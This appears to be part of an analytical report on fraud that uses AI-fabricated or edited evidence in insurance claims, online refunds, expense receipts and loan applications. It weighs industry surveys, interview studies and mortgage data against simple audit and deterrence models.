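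Exaggeration was already the most common type of fraud in the ABI's figures. In 2024 it accounted for £466 million, or 40% of the total. For 2023, Which? gives a figure of 25,700 exaggerated claims worth £407 million. The average of £15,800 is higher than the average for all detected fraud, but it may overstate how much a typical exaggerator adds. The ABI defines exaggerated loss as deliberately raising the cost of a claim above its true value, but does not specify whether it counts the whole claim or only the added part.

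Insurance Post's *Axa*, an undated article that probably predates image generators, gives a much smaller figure for the amount people add to a claim. It reports that about 200,000 people a year were adding an average of £607 to their home claims, or £121 million a year in total. If that is right, people exaggerated home claims more than ten times as often as insurers detected property fraud of any kind in 2024. The estimate deserves little weight without knowing Axa's method, but £607 is a believable amount to add to a real loss.

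Whether it is worth adding a false £607 to a claim depends largely on what the insurer does with the rest of the claim. Aviva rejects the entire claim if it finds fraud in any part. Suppose a householder has £4,000 of real water damage and adds £607 using free and convincing fabricated evidence. The penalty, B, is £4,000, so the rule from the earlier sections gives an audit rate of 607 / (607 + 4,000), or 13%. If the insurer still paid the genuine £4,000 and the householder faced no other penalty, the insurer would have to audit every claim.

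### Who would edit a photo

Verisk's *State of Insurance Fraud Study* (2026) surveyed 1,000 consumers and 300 insurance professionals at manager level or above in the United States about fabricated evidence in insurance claims. The survey ran in December 2025 and January 2026. Verisk sells fraud detection to insurers, so it benefits if the results worry them.

Thirty-six percent of consumers said they would be at least somewhat likely to slightly alter a photo or document to help a claim, even if this broke the insurer's rules. The share fell steeply with age.

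| Generation | At least somewhat likely to make a small edit |
|---|---|
| Gen Z | 55% |
| Millennials | 49% |
| Gen X | 28% |
| Baby boomers | 12% |

A "small edit" might mean brightening a dark photo, so these figures do not measure how many people would commit fraud. The answers about particular edits are more informative. Only 15% thought it acceptable to edit a photo so that damage looked worse, 13% to create a photo of damage that never happened, and 11% to change the amount on an invoice or receipt. Some of those answers may be careless, and people who find an edit acceptable would not necessarily make it. In Verisk's own report, the share who accept cropping out the background is 39%, not the 49% that PropertyCasualty360 gave.

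Even so, 13% is large compared with the 8% rate of false claims found by the European insurer that Dionne and colleagues studied. If even a small part of that 13% had the opportunity to act on their view and did so, insurers would notice the cost. A single survey cannot show whether the age gap means that fraud will grow as younger people buy more insurance, that younger people know the tools better, or that people care less about rules until they are older.

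Sixty per cent of the consumers expected anyone who was caught to face legal action or criminal charges, and 57% expected the insurer to deny the claim. But only 21% thought insurers were very likely to detect an edit to a real photo. In the terms of the audit model, people seem to expect a large penalty but a small chance of being caught. Insurers might therefore gain more from persuading customers that they check claims than from threatening harsher punishment.

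Most of the professionals were confident that they could detect edited photos and videos, yet 66% believed that fraud with digital media goes undetected often or very often. They may have been thinking of their own company when they gave the first answer and of the whole industry when they gave the second. Their confidence is also hard to reconcile with the tests in which experienced people did no better than chance. When asked about obstacles, 38% said their tools missed too many fakes and 35% said the tools flagged too many genuine items.

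Some of the survey's most striking results are weak evidence. Ninety-eight per cent of the professionals agreed that AI editing tools were driving a rise in fraud, but people tend to agree with survey statements. The 99% who had come across manipulated or AI-altered documents would include a manager who had seen one altered invoice in a career.

### Detected fraud and actual fraud

The number of fraud cases that insurers detect depends on both the number of false claims and the share they catch. If insurers caught 67% of false claims in 2024, the rate that Dionne and colleagues calculated for their red-flag rule, then the 96,500 detected cases came from about 144,000 false claims. If better forgeries lowered that rate to 60% in 2025, the 93,900 detected cases came from about 156,500. Actual fraud would then have risen by 9% while detected fraud fell by 2.7%. Nobody knows the true detection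 rates, so the published totals are compatible with either a rise or a fall in actual fraud.

Insurers also change how much effort they put into detecting fraud. The law firm Browne Jacobson says insurers together spend £200 million a year on fighting fraud, and that the increase in detected fraud is struggling to keep pace with this spending. Insurers may have already caught the easy cases, or fraud may have become harder to detect. The firm also notes that the FCA expects insurers to remove unnecessary friction from claims, which limits how many checks they can add.

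Insurers' totals for detected fraud may also include some honest claims, since Aviva counts "suspect" claims and Allianz "suspected" ones. An insurer that adopts a detector with a high false alarm rate could report more suspected fraud without catching any more actual fraud.

Insurers are probably more likely to miss small exaggerations than large ones, because auditing a small exaggeration rarely pays for itself. Similarly, according to an article by Verisk, insurers often flag major document frauds but miss many small edits to genuine documents. Neil Jones, who heads Verisk's claims investigation unit, warns in the article that fraudsters may test several insurers and concentrate on the weakest. If so, an insurer that improves its checks could reduce its own fraud without reducing the industry's total.

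Deloitte's *UK property insurance claims expected to hit record high for 2025* estimated property payouts of £6.1 billion for 2025, slightly more than in 2024. The £189 million of property fraud that insurers detected in 2024 equals about 3% of that. The £6.1 billion already includes undetected fraud, because insurers paid those claims.

In a study by Dionne and colleagues, 55 supposedly clean files turned out to contain signs of fraud. This suggests that a careful second look would find some missed fraud, although such signs are not proof and the study predates image generators.

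### How many claims contain AI-made evidence

None of the British insurers gives a figure for synthetic evidence. Aviva reports a growing number of claims with AI-generated images and manipulated documents, especially in motor insurance. Zurich lists AI-generated evidence alongside staged accidents and fake policies. Admiral says it regularly receives manipulated images and fabricated documents, but its published examples could have been made with ordinary editing software. In one, somebody changed the number plate on a photo of a damaged car to claim twice, a fake that can be easy to spot with both photos but impossible with only one. In the other, somebody used Photoshop to add damage to the rear of a vehicle.

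The general fraud rates in circulation are no better. In *The new face of insurance fraud?*, written for the software company SAS, Hall says that one in seven claims is "proven to be fraudulent" and that the average fake claim costs £84,000. Hall credits the payments company Adyen but doesn't explain how the figures were calculated. The average is almost six times the ABI's figure for 2025. It may be the ABI's early count of 84,400 fraudulent claims for 2023, misread as pounds, but this is a guess. Neither of Hall's figures is usable, and neither concerns AI.

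Verisk's survey could easily lead to another such statistic. It found that 62% of consumers believe people use AI to manipulate claim documents often or very often, and 29% chose the option defined as more than half of the time. These are guesses by people who have never seen an insurer's files. They reflect how much consumers trust other customers and don't measure the share of claims with fake evidence.

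A proper estimate would require auditing a random sample of claims, including those that had raised no suspicion. If about 2% of claims were false, roughly 3,000 accurate audits would be enough to measure that share to within half a percentage point. At €280 each, they would cost about €840,000, very little compared with the £200 million that British insurers spend on fraud each year. An audit of the car would show that the dent was not there, but not whether the picture came from an AI model, an editing program or a photo of another car. The available detectors are unreliable at determining this, but insurers can make most payment decisions without knowing it.

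### Honest claims written by a chatbot

All these counts rest on the assumption that anyone who makes a false claim is dishonest. AXA's customer guide, *Making Claims Clear*, says that customers commit fraud if, among other things, they provide evidence for a claim that they know to be untrue. Whether a customer has committed this form of fraud therefore depends on what they knew, which is harder to establish when a chatbot is involved.

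Insurance Times' *How should the industry adapt to AI written insured submissions* describes how AI mistakes in applications and claims become misrepresentations that the customer never intended. Suppose a householder tells a chatbot that a leak has soaked the living-room carpet and asks for a letter to the insurer. The chatbot writes that the carpet is beyond repair and that the family turned off the water at once. The householder said neither, but sends the letter without reading it closely. If the carpet only needed drying, the insurer has received a claim that the householder did not mean to inflate.

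In Verisk's survey, 41% of consumers thought it acceptable to repair a blurry or damaged photo so that the damage was visible. An AI tool that sharpens a blurry photo fills in detail the camera never recorded, and it may add a crack that isn't there. Just over half of the insurance professionals in the survey believed that at least half of the policyholders who alter photos or documents do not realise that this may count as fraud. This is only their opinion, though insurers might be expected to take a harsher view of customers.

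The trade press devoted a good part of its November 2026 coverage to fabricated evidence in insurance claims. In *How ChatGPT is turning honest claimants into insurance fraudsters*, Hughes (2026) argues that insurers and technology providers both have to act. In *The changing face of insurance fraudsters*, Worsfold (2026) writes that it is getting harder to tell deliberate deception from opportunism and financial hardship. Karl Parr, a claims director at Axa, worries in *Axa's Parr warns AI-assisted claims risk normalising fraud* (Hughes, 2026) that these claims could make fraud seem normal, and he wants opportunistic fraud to become socially unacceptable.

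Parr's concern fits the model in which conscience keeps most people honest. Someone who would never type a false figure into a form might accept one that a chatbot suggests, or ask it to make the claim "stronger" without asking how. Such a person falls somewhere between an honest claimant and a fraudster, and lying feels less wrong to them because the software does the fabricating. No one knows how many people behave this way.

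The threat of an audit can deter dishonest claimants but not careless ones, who don't know that their claims are wrong, so auditing careless claimants has to pay for itself through the money it recovers. If an audit costs £280 and the typical error adds £607 to a claim, auditing breaks even only when 46% of the audited claims contain such an error. It would be cheaper to ask customers to confirm the main facts in their own words before the insurer considers the claim.

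If the insurer treats the error as fraud and rejects the whole claim, auditing the householder with £4,000 of real damage saves £4,607 instead of £607, and audits break even when only 6% of the audited claims contain an error. The rule that deters deliberate exaggeration also gives the insurer a financial reason to call a mistake fraud. Bourgeon and Picard found a similar incentive in insurers that look for small-print reasons to pay less, but there the customer typically lost part of the claim, whereas here a customer could lose all of it because of a sentence that a chatbot added.

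Chatbots can also make a claim more expensive to handle without making it false. *How the rise in AI claimants could change PI* (Barry, 2026) reports that claimants in professional indemnity insurance, which covers professionals such as accountants when clients demand compensation, now use AI to produce increasingly sophisticated pseudo-legal demands. An insurer has to spend time answering a long legal letter whether or not the complaint has merit, and the sender may have produced the letter in only a few minutes.

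## Fabricated evidence in refunds and expense claims

Many refunds and expense claims are so small that payers tend to decide them from the photo or receipt alone. An insurer that doubts a £4,000 claim for water damage can send somebody to look at the ceiling, but a shop would usually spend more on getting a snapped phone case back and examining it than the case is worth. The cost of faking evidence used to discourage people from doing it for such small sums, but forgery is now too cheap to deter them.

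### From photo to refund

Large Chinese shopping platforms offer *refund-only* settlements, in which the buyer gets the money back and keeps the goods. The buyer describes the problem in the platform's app and usually adds a photo. Software may approve the request at once, based on the price, certain words in the complaint and the buyer's history. Otherwise the merchant can refund the buyer, ask for more evidence, offer an exchange or refuse. If the merchant refuses, the buyer can ask the platform to decide. The merchant can appeal if the platform orders a refund.

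Xiao (肖, 2026) describes a dispute of this kind in *AI“图”谋不轨乱象频发，电商售后如何堵住漏洞？*, a report for the Chinese newspaper Workers' Daily. A buyer told Li Ran, who sells clothes online, that a garment didn't fit. They agreed that the buyer would cut it up and get a refund. The buyer's photo showed oddly regular, saw-toothed cuts, and the garment's bow and pattern were missing. An AI tool also suggested that the photo was a composite. When Li listed the problems, the buyer dropped the request, but filed it again the next day and asked the platform to step in. Li refused to pay, but the platform refunded the buyer.

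Li's condition made economic sense because a buyer who really cuts up a garment has nothing left to wear or sell, and so cannot profit from lying about the size. But an edited photo lets the buyer keep the garment and still get the refund.

Repeat offenders sometimes end up in court. In Hengshan, a county in Hunan province, a court convicted a man of fraud for using AI to make photos of durians and other expensive fruit look rotten or mouldy. He obtained more than 100 refunds on fruit worth over 16,000 yuan (about $2,300) and resold the perfectly good fruit. The refunds averaged roughly 160 yuan, and a merchant who had lost only that much would probably not have gone to the police.

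### What merchants and platform workers describe

The most detailed account of these disputes is the Chinese refund study by Zhang and colleagues, a different team from the one that tested AI models on receipts. Zhang's team interviewed 29 people for an average of 48 minutes each. Seventeen had worked for merchants and 13 for platforms, with one person counted in both groups.

The study divides refund fraud into four phases. Before shipment, organised groups use many accounts to collect coupons and shipping subsidies, and they use generative models to give those accounts a believable history. During the dispute, buyers submit fabricated evidence. During the return, some send back counterfeit goods after the platform has paid. In the communication phase, which can overlap with the others, buyers threaten merchants with bad reviews or complaints to regulators.

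Generative models seem to matter most in the dispute phase, since swapping goods and threatening a shopkeeper never required them. The interviewees described fake images of mould on durians, cracks along the edge of a shoe and a plastic phone case snapped neatly in the middle. One platform worker had seen forged messages in which a merchant appeared to agree to a refund. Some buyers still damage the real goods, for example by tearing holes in clothes, but this ruins at least part of what they hoped to keep, while editing a photo leaves the goods intact.

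A fruit merchant found that somebody had used one altered photo to claim compensation from four shops at the same time. Each shop saw only one complaint about one order, so its own records showed no pattern. Merchants partly address this by posting suspicious pictures in group chats. A shared database would work better, but ten of the 29 interviewees thought privacy rules were an obstacle.

An after-sales worker for Taobao said refund-only requests of up to 20 yuan, about $3, are "basically directly approved". People review some of the larger ones, but a worker at another platform, Dewu, said a request goes through by default if the reviewer can't find anything wrong with it. Reviewers have little reason to look hard. One said workers who miss their response-rate target lose a bonus, and the Taobao worker said nobody gets a reward for stopping a fraud.

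When a picture looks suspicious, merchants often ask for a video or photos from more angles. One reviewer said people with fabricated evidence usually can't supply them. But merchants can't force buyers to cooperate. An electronics merchant said most buyers decline to film themselves opening a parcel, and others say they have already thrown the item away.

A buyer's refusal to send a video is weak evidence of a false request because honest buyers refuse too. Suppose that 2% of requests are false, and that 90% of dishonest buyers and 60% of honest ones refuse. A refusal then raises the chance that a request is false from 2% to only about 3%. These rates are invented, and real ones can't be drawn from the interviews because merchants rarely learn which of the buyers who refused were honest.

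For the same reason, the study can't show how common refund fraud is or how much of it involves AI. Zhang and colleagues recruited people who had dealt with refund fraud and relied on their memories, and they interviewed no buyers. Merchants can't report fakes that fooled them, and some of the photos they remember as fake may have been genuine, since several said they couldn't prove their suspicions. The study's evidence on how the refund process works is much stronger, because merchants and platform workers described many of the same weaknesses from opposite sides.

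### Why merchants give up

An insurer that audits a claim can act on what it finds. A merchant has to pay for the proof and then persuade the platform. If an appeal costs c in working time, succeeds with probability q and recovers a refund of t, it is worthwhile only when

t > c / q.

Suppose an appeal costs a shop 15 yuan in labor and one in three succeeds. Appealing is then worthwhile only for refunds above 45 yuan. If the dispute also provokes a bad review that costs the shop 50 yuan in lost sales, the threshold rises to 195 yuan, which is more than the average order in the Hengshan case.

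The amounts are hypothetical, but the interviews suggest both costs matter. Twelve of the 17 merchants complained that assembling proof takes far more effort than asking for a refund, and 11 described managing their reputation and avoiding platform penalties. One said a bad review costs more than the sale of several items, so if a buyer wants ten yuan, "you can just give". Li Ran likewise told Xiao that refusing a refund can hurt a shop's rating and make it less visible in the app.

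A toy merchant who keeps surveillance footage of every shipment recovered 50 yuan from a platform only after the media took up the case. Footage helps fruit sellers even less, because a video of a perfect durian leaving the warehouse doesn't show its condition three days later. Even an accurate inspection of returned goods can come too late to recover a refund. A clothing merchant said that once the platform has paid the buyer and closed the case, it is very hard to get the money back, even if the returned goods turn out to be wrong.

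The buyer risks much less. Another merchant in the study said dishonest buyers are betting that nobody can tell, and "if they lose, they still keep the item". Wang Jialin, a lawyer quoted by Xiao, points out that buyers can open another account if the platform only closes the first. The penalty, B, is close to zero in that case.

### Who bears the loss

Who pays for a false refund depends on the platform and probably on the amount. The Taobao worker called the automatic approvals below 20 yuan "our internal loss", which suggests the platform covers some of them. But Zhang and colleagues report that merchants generally pay for refund-only policies and cannot opt out. Several merchants described these refunds as a routine expense.

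When the merchant pays for refunds, the platform has too little reason to check the requests. Suppose a proper review costs five yuan and 10% of requests are false. Reviewing a 20-yuan refund prevents an average loss of two yuan, so automatic approval is cheaper whoever bears the loss. Reviewing a 160-yuan refund prevents an average loss of 16 yuan, so a platform that paid its own refunds would review it. If the merchant bears the loss, the platform spends the five yuan and the merchant gets the 16, so automatic approval is still cheaper for the platform. Their interests therefore conflict mainly over mid-sized refunds, although automatic approval looks most careless for tiny ones.

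Platforms also have good reasons to favour buyers. Wu Shenkuo, a law professor quoted by Xiao, says that refund-only rules were meant to make it cheaper for consumers to enforce their rights, although some platforms have leaned too far. An honest buyer with a rotten durian can't easily prove it either. Merchants also sell more when buyers trust the platform. A platform that is too generous with merchants' money might lose merchants, but that threat is weak where many shops sell the same goods. One merchant said sellers are "always in a weak position" when supply is abundant.

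The problem is smaller when the party that pays for refunds can choose the refund rule. Sellers in Amazon's warehouse programme decide whether to allow refunds without return on cheap items, so they can weigh the losses from false refunds against the savings on shipping and handling.

Other buyers eventually pay part of the cost. The fruit merchant in the Chinese study earns about one yuan per order. If an order sells for 30 yuan, one false refund wipes out the profit on 30 orders. With one false refund in every 30 orders, the merchant earns nothing and has to raise prices by a little over 3% to restore the original profit. Wang expects merchants to raise prices in this way to cover their losses. A merchant who can't, because competitors sell less perishable goods or attract fewer dishonest buyers, has to accept the loss or stop selling.

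### Refund abuse in other countries

Refund-only policies are common outside China. Zhang and colleagues compared 14 e-commerce platforms, including Amazon, eBay, Walmart, Temu and TikTok Shop, and found that all allow a full refund without a return in at least some cases. The study lists price as a criterion for five platforms and lists no criteria for another five because they don't disclose any.

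There is much less data on abuse. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 survey from the Merchant Risk Council, a trade association, in which 57% of merchants said that refund and policy abuse had increased over the past year. This figure doesn't measure the size of the increase, so a shop whose false refunds went from 2.0% to 2.1% would count the same as one where they doubled. The survey category also includes returning worn clothes and breaking promotion rules, neither of which requires a fake photo. The National Retail Federation's estimate of total American returns has a similar limitation, because it covers returns for every reason.

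Individual cases show that sellers outside China face the same kind of claim. *AI reviews are the latest threat to online sellers* (Scott, 2025) reports warnings from sellers on Vinted, a second-hand clothes marketplace, and from Airbnb about AI-made images of damage. *This photo looks harmless* (2026) describes an Australian make-up artist with a small business who now checks customers' photos with detection software and asks anyone who reports a broken product to show it on a live video call. Such a call takes perhaps ten minutes of both people's time, which is a lot for a low-priced item such as a lipstick, but it may be worthwhile if it discourages other people from making false claims.

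Sellers can also use fake photos. International Business Times UK's *Airbnb Traveller Hit With A$1,700 Damage Claim* (2026) reports on a host who demanded A$1,700 from a guest based on a toilet photo that the guest said was AI-generated. Airbnb eventually rejected the host's request. A guest has good reason to study a photo and argue with a platform for days over A$1,700, but may just pay a charge of A$40 for a stained towel, for the same reason that merchants pay small refunds.

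There is no figure for any country on what share of refund requests rely on synthetic evidence. A retailer could measure this by requiring a random sample of customers who would normally be allowed to keep the goods to return them, then comparing the goods with the photos. At around $30 per return for shipping and handling, a sample of 3,000 would cost about $90,000. The retailer could not check every claim, because some customers would have thrown the goods away and a few dishonest ones would say that they had.

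### Checking an employee's receipt

Employers reimburse expenses such as business-trip meals based on receipts, much as shops give refunds based on photos. According to *Use of AI receipts in expense fraud soars* (Gaetano, 2026), AI has overtaken templates from dubious websites as the most common way to fake receipts.

An employer has an advantage over a shop because many business purchases leave a record that the employee didn't make. When an employee pays with a company card, the card company records the amount, the time and a code for the type of business. Software can compare these with the receipt. If a $100 restaurant receipt has no matching payment, the employee probably didn't buy the meal with that card. If the receipt says $140 and the card was charged $100, somebody has inflated the receipt. This comparison works however realistic the receipt looks.

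PYMNTS's *AI-Generated Fake Receipts Now Make Up 71% of Expense Fraud* (2026) calls this matching the only defence left, which goes too far. Matching doesn't help when the employee paid in cash or with a personal card, unless the employer also gets records from the employee's bank. It also shows that a purchase happened, but not why, so a family dinner charged to a company card would match its receipt. In a survey by Emburse, which sells expense software, more than a quarter of American employees admitted passing off personal purchases as business expenses because of their finances.

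Where no card record exists, software looks for unusual behaviour. The Star's *When it comes to spotting fake receipts, it’s AI vs AI* (2025) describes how AppZen, whose software audits expense reports, first flags spending that is unusual for the time of day or the employee's job. It then checks those receipts for signs that a chatbot made them, such as the same details appearing on receipts from different restaurants. In one case it found a batch of AI-made receipts for flights and hotels in Bangkok, and further investigation showed that the employee had never been there.

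### How expense-software firms count fakes

Software firms publish more numbers about fake receipts than insurers or retailers do about fake photos, but they count different things.

| Firm | What the figure measures | Period | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppZen | AI-made share of the fraudulent receipts it caught | Reported September 2025 | About 30% |
| AppZen | AI-made share of fraudulent documents submitted | September 2025 | About 14% |
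| AppZen | AI-made share of the fake receipts it flagged | Mid-May 2026 | 70.8% |
| Expensify | AI-made receipts detected, out of millions processed | Reported September 2025 | Hundreds a month |
| SAP Concur | Audited receipts flagged as possibly AI-made | Reported September 2025 | About 1% |
| Emburse | Surveyed workers who admit faking a receipt with AI | Reported June 2026 | 34% |

AppZen's three figures are shares of the fake receipts it found, not of all receipts. The rise from zero in March 2025 to 70.8% fourteen months later shows that AI has replaced templates as the usual way to fake a receipt, but it isn't enough to show that employees cheat more. AppZen's co-founder Kunal Verma says in Treasury News Network's *Fake Receipts Taken over by Generative AI* that fakes remain "an extremely small percentage" of what employees submit.

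AppZen's two figures from autumn 2025 also lead to different conclusions. The company said it was catching about 30% more fraudulent receipts than in May 2024, or 130 for every 100 it caught then. If 30% of those 130 are AI-made, there are 39 AI fakes and 91 others, so AI has displaced some of the older methods as well as adding new fraud. But ICAEW's *Expenses fraud* (2025) repeats a share of 14% from the Financial Times. At that share, there would be 18 AI fakes and 112 others, and fraud by the older methods would have grown too. The 14% may cover invoices and other documents as well as receipts, which would explain the difference. AppZen had also just built a new detector, so part of the 30% rise could come from better detection.

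The figures from Expensify and SAP Concur are closer to a real rate because they compare suspected fakes with all the receipts each firm checked, but they differ widely. If Expensify found 900 AI-made receipts among two million, its rate would be 0.045%, less than a twentieth of SAP Concur's 1%. Expensify may miss many fakes, or SAP Concur's customers may send it riskier receipts to audit. SAP Concur also counts receipts that are only "potentially" AI-made, so its figure may include genuine ones. If the true share were 0.045% at both firms, at most one in 22 of the receipts SAP Concur flagged would be AI-made.

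Emburse's survey gives by far the highest estimate of how many people fake receipts with AI. TechFinitive's *Real vs fake receipts* reports that 34% of the 2,000 professionals surveyed in the United States and Britain admitted doing so, including 40% of the Americans. AppZen caught 745 employees at 174 companies over fourteen months, or about four per company. Even if it missed nine in ten, the total would be only about 43 per company, and many of its customers are probably large. The two figures can't both be good estimates of how common this is. It seems implausible that a third of office workers have done it, and Emburse benefits from a worrying result.

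The American answers suggest why people fake receipts. According to PYMNTS, 19% had invented a purchase, 15% had inflated a real one and 6% had recreated a lost receipt. PYMNTS describes these as shares of those who had faked a receipt, but they add up to 40%, so they are probably shares of all American respondents. If so, about 15% of those who admitted faking a receipt (6 of every 40) were claiming money their employer owed them. A firm that counts fake receipts counts these people as fraudsters. AppZen's chief executive, Anant Kale, told The New York Times that an employee's first fake often replaces a lost receipt for a real expense, and that employees who get away with it do it again.

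### Small amounts and large penalties

The 1,471 AI-made receipts that AppZen caught totaled $148,143, or about $100 each. Template fakes averaged $182. Verma thinks employees deliberately keep the amounts below the limit under which a company approves claims automatically, and cites one person who submitted 45 fakes averaging just under $50. That is plausible for repeat offenders, but the average would also fall if free tools attracted people with smaller claims who would never have paid a website for a template. The theory predicts this when f drops, and the averages alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

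An employee should be much easier to deter than an anonymous shopper. If a fake receipt claims $100 and costs $1 to make, and an employee who is caught loses a job worth $5,000 to them, the employer has to audit only 1.9% of claims to deter the fraud. For a shopper who faces no penalty, the rate is 99%. But employers may never audit claims below an automatic approval limit, and in that case even a large penalty deters nobody. Checking about one in 50 of these small claims at random would be enough to deter employees, as long as they knew about the checks and believed that the company would act.

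Companies may not act so firmly. Treasury News Network reports a 41% repeat-offender rate at one of America's ten largest companies, which would be surprising if the company dismissed people after their first fake. Dismissal would also be harsh for someone who had recreated a lost lunch receipt. *Fraudulent filings*, an Accounting Today article by a firm citing its own survey, says the vast majority of incorrect expense reports are mistakes.

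The cases that reach professional fraud examiners are much larger. In a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, about 13% of cases involved inflated or invented expenses, and the median loss was $50,000, according to The Star. The survey includes hardly any ordinary cheating because the association asks each member for the largest case of the past 18 months. At AppZen's average of $100, a $50,000 loss would take 500 fake receipts. A company that never checks small claims might pay them one at a time.

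## Fabricated documents in lending

A lender may lend several hundred thousand dollars because of a fake payslip. The borrower may still repay it all with interest, but if not, the lender may not find out for years. By contrast, an employer that reimburses a fake lunch receipt loses about $100 and rarely gets it back.

### What the documents stand for

A lender needs to know who an applicant is and what they earn, own and owe. Applicants usually prove this with documents, although someone else often has a record of it too.

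| Fact | Usual documents | Who else may have a record |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Passport, driving licence | The office that issued it |
| Income | Payslips, tax forms, a letter from an employer or accountant | Employer, payroll firm, tax office |
| Assets | Bank and investment statements | Bank or brokerage |
| Existing debts | Loan and credit card statements | Other lenders, credit bureaus |

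A lender can check an applicant's debts by getting a credit report directly from a bureau. Identity cards have engraving and special inks, which image generators imitated badly in Vinogradov's tests. Evidence of income and assets usually consists of ordinary files that the applicant passes on to the lender. *Liar's Loan?* (Jiang, Nelson and Vytlacil, 2014) considers income the easiest of these facts to falsify, because borrowers and brokers know how it affects approval and because proof of income is often harder to obtain than a bank statement.

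No document proves some of the facts that lenders rely on, such as whether a buyer intends to live in the house. A buyer who plans to rent it out can get a lower interest rate by promising to live there.

Landlords also use payslips and bank statements to judge whether a tenant can pay the rent. Lenders to small businesses rely on accounts and invoices, which the business may have written. In all these cases, the lender or landlord has to check the documents before agreeing to the loan or tenancy. With ordinary debt, as in Townsend's model, a lender doesn't need to audit a borrower who keeps paying, but that doesn't help the lender choose whom to lend to.

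### What a default reveals

A lender that doesn't check documents at the start can learn that they were false only from defaults, which come after it has lent the money. Honest borrowers also default when they lose a job, fall ill or get divorced. Suppose 50 of 1,000 borrowers used false documents, and 30% of them default, compared with 3% of the honest borrowers. The lender sees 15 defaults by borrowers who lied and about 29 by honest ones. Only about a third of the defaulters lied, and 35 of the 50 borrowers who lied never default, so the lender doesn't find them.

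It can also come very late. Jiang and colleagues studied a large American mortgage bank that made about 20,000 loans in the first half of 2004 and more than 154,000 in the second half of 2006. Loans for which the bank had checked little paperwork began to perform considerably worse than the others only in 2007, after the bank had made most of the loans in the study. Rising house prices had probably hidden the problem, since a borrower who can't afford the payments can sell or refinance while prices are going up. Where prices had recently risen fast, the bank's borrowers were less likely to fall behind in the first year but more likely to do so eventually.

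### American mortgages without verification

That bank's records are the best evidence on what happens when a lender stops verifying. In a *low-documentation mortgage*, the borrower states an income and the lender asks for little or no proof. The industry called these "liar's loans". Jiang and colleagues obtained the records of all 721,767 loans the bank made between January 2004 and February 2008, and followed the payments until January 2009. About 70% were low-documentation loans, compared with 20% in a commercial database covering much of the market. The researchers counted a loan as delinquent if the borrower was at least 60 days behind on payments or had lost the house.

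| Who arranged the loan | Delinquent, full documentation | Delinquent, low documentation |
|---|---|---|
| The bank itself | 13.2% | 18.0% |
| Correspondents (brokers with close, long-term ties to the bank) | 18.9% | 29.3% |
| Other brokers | 24.6% | 33.1% |

The borrowers whose paperwork the bank waived looked just as creditworthy in its records as those who supplied it. Jiang and colleagues calculated that differences in recorded characteristics, such as credit scores and the size of the loan relative to the house, accounted for less than a tenth of each gap in delinquency. Nearly all of the extra delinquency therefore came from something the bank had not observed. By contrast, recorded differences accounted for about three-quarters of the gap between brokers' loans and the bank's own, so the bank could have seen most of that risk in its own files.

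Stated income was part of the problem. Borrowers who reported higher incomes were less likely to fall behind if their loans were fully documented, but more likely to fall behind if they had low-documentation loans from brokers. This is hard to explain unless many of the high incomes reported on the low-documentation loans were false.

Jiang and colleagues estimated how much low-documentation borrowers overstated their income. They measured how income varied with age, credit score, neighbourhood and similar characteristics among fully documented borrowers who were not self-employed, then used the results to predict what low-documentation borrowers earned. On average, these borrowers had stated $1,830 a month more than predicted, or 28.7% above their estimated true income.

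The researchers also tested whether this excess predicted delinquency. Among brokers' loans, an increase of one standard deviation in the excess was associated with a delinquency rate 1.4 percentage points higher with loan terms held constant, and 4.0 points higher when the terms could vary. Most of the damage therefore seems to come from the larger loan that an inflated income makes possible. Among fully documented loans, people who earned more than predicted were slightly less likely to fall behind, presumably because their stated income was real.

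These estimates are better for groups than for individuals. The prediction explained only 6.9% of the variation in income, so a borrower who stated more than predicted may have had a good job. The average depends on the assumption that low-documentation borrowers actually earned no more than similar people who proved their income. Bocian and Ernst, commenting on an early draft, wanted the study to control for changes in house prices in each metropolitan area. The published version controls for prices by state, which only partly addresses their concern because prices can fall much faster in one city than in another city of the same state. Still, house prices would be an unlikely explanation for the reversal between documented and undocumented income.

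The bank charged very little for the risk. Borrowers with low-documentation fixed-rate loans paid 0.24 percentage points more in interest, or about $46 a month on a typical loan, while low documentation raised the chance of delinquency by 9.4 percentage points. Over three years, the extra interest came to about $1,660. That would cover the extra delinquencies only if each one cost less than about $17,600, or under 7% of the average loan made in 2006. More than half of the delinquent loans had already ended in foreclosure or a sale at a loss by January 2009.

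Garmaise (2015), in *Borrower Misreporting and Loan Performance*, detected misreporting from the assets borrowers reported, without predicting anyone's income. True savings are about as likely to fall just below a round number as just above it. But significantly more borrowers reported assets just above such thresholds than just below, which suggests that some had rounded up. The delinquency rate was almost 25 percentage points higher among borrowers just above a threshold than among those just below, compared with an average rate of 20%. When nobody had verified the assets, the difference was more than 40 points.

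Having $1,000 less than stated can't do much harm to a borrower's finances, so the rounding is more likely a sign of larger lies elsewhere in the application, or of a borrower who was already desperate for the loan. Garmaise found that adding such signs to a risk model helped it identify bad loans but also led it to misclassify some safe ones. A liar can also easily avoid this red flag by claiming $53,418 in savings instead of $50,000.

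### From unverified income to forged income

A lender that accepts a forged payslip is in the same position as the mortgage bank, except that it does not know the loan is poorly documented. The bank could charge more for its low-documentation loans, although it did not charge enough. The deceived lender records the loan as fully documented and gives the borrower the best rate. If forgery spreads, the gap between the table's two columns should narrow because the first column gets worse.

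A lender could therefore test for false payslips by tracking whether income still predicts repayment among loans it believes it has verified. If the relationship weakens, or reverses as it did on the brokers' loans, many of the payslips are probably false. The test uses data the lender already has and needs no image detector, but it works only after enough borrowers have missed payments.

The size of the American problem doesn't carry over so easily to forged documents. The bank openly offered loans without full proof, and overstating income on a form takes less nerve than forging a payslip, so fewer people will forge one, although those who do may be worse risks. The delinquency rates also come from a housing crash, and the bank sold more than 85% of its loans to investors, which gave it less reason to check them.

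Investors also had to rely on sellers' descriptions of the loans. *Asset Quality Misrepresentation by Financial Intermediaries* reports that sellers misrepresented 7–14% of the loans in such deals, and that these loans had a 70% higher default rate. Better checks on borrowers' documents would not have stopped a seller from changing the description afterwards.

### How many false applicants a lender can afford

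A hypothetical lender makes personal loans of $10,000. It earns a margin of m = $600 on each repaid loan, after funding and running costs, and loses L = $6,000 on each default. Honest borrowers default at a rate of h = 3%, and borrowers with undetected false documents default at a rate of f = 30%.

An honest borrower earns the lender 0.97 × $600 − 0.03 × $6,000 = $402 on average. A false one loses it $1,380. The profit disappears when the share of false applicants among those approved reaches

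(m − h(m + L)) / ((f − h)(m + L)),

which is 22.6% here. The answer depends mainly on f.

| Default rate among false applicants | Average result per false applicant | Share of false applicants that removes the profit |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | +$270 | None |
| 10% | −$60 | 87% |
| 20% | −$720 | 36% |
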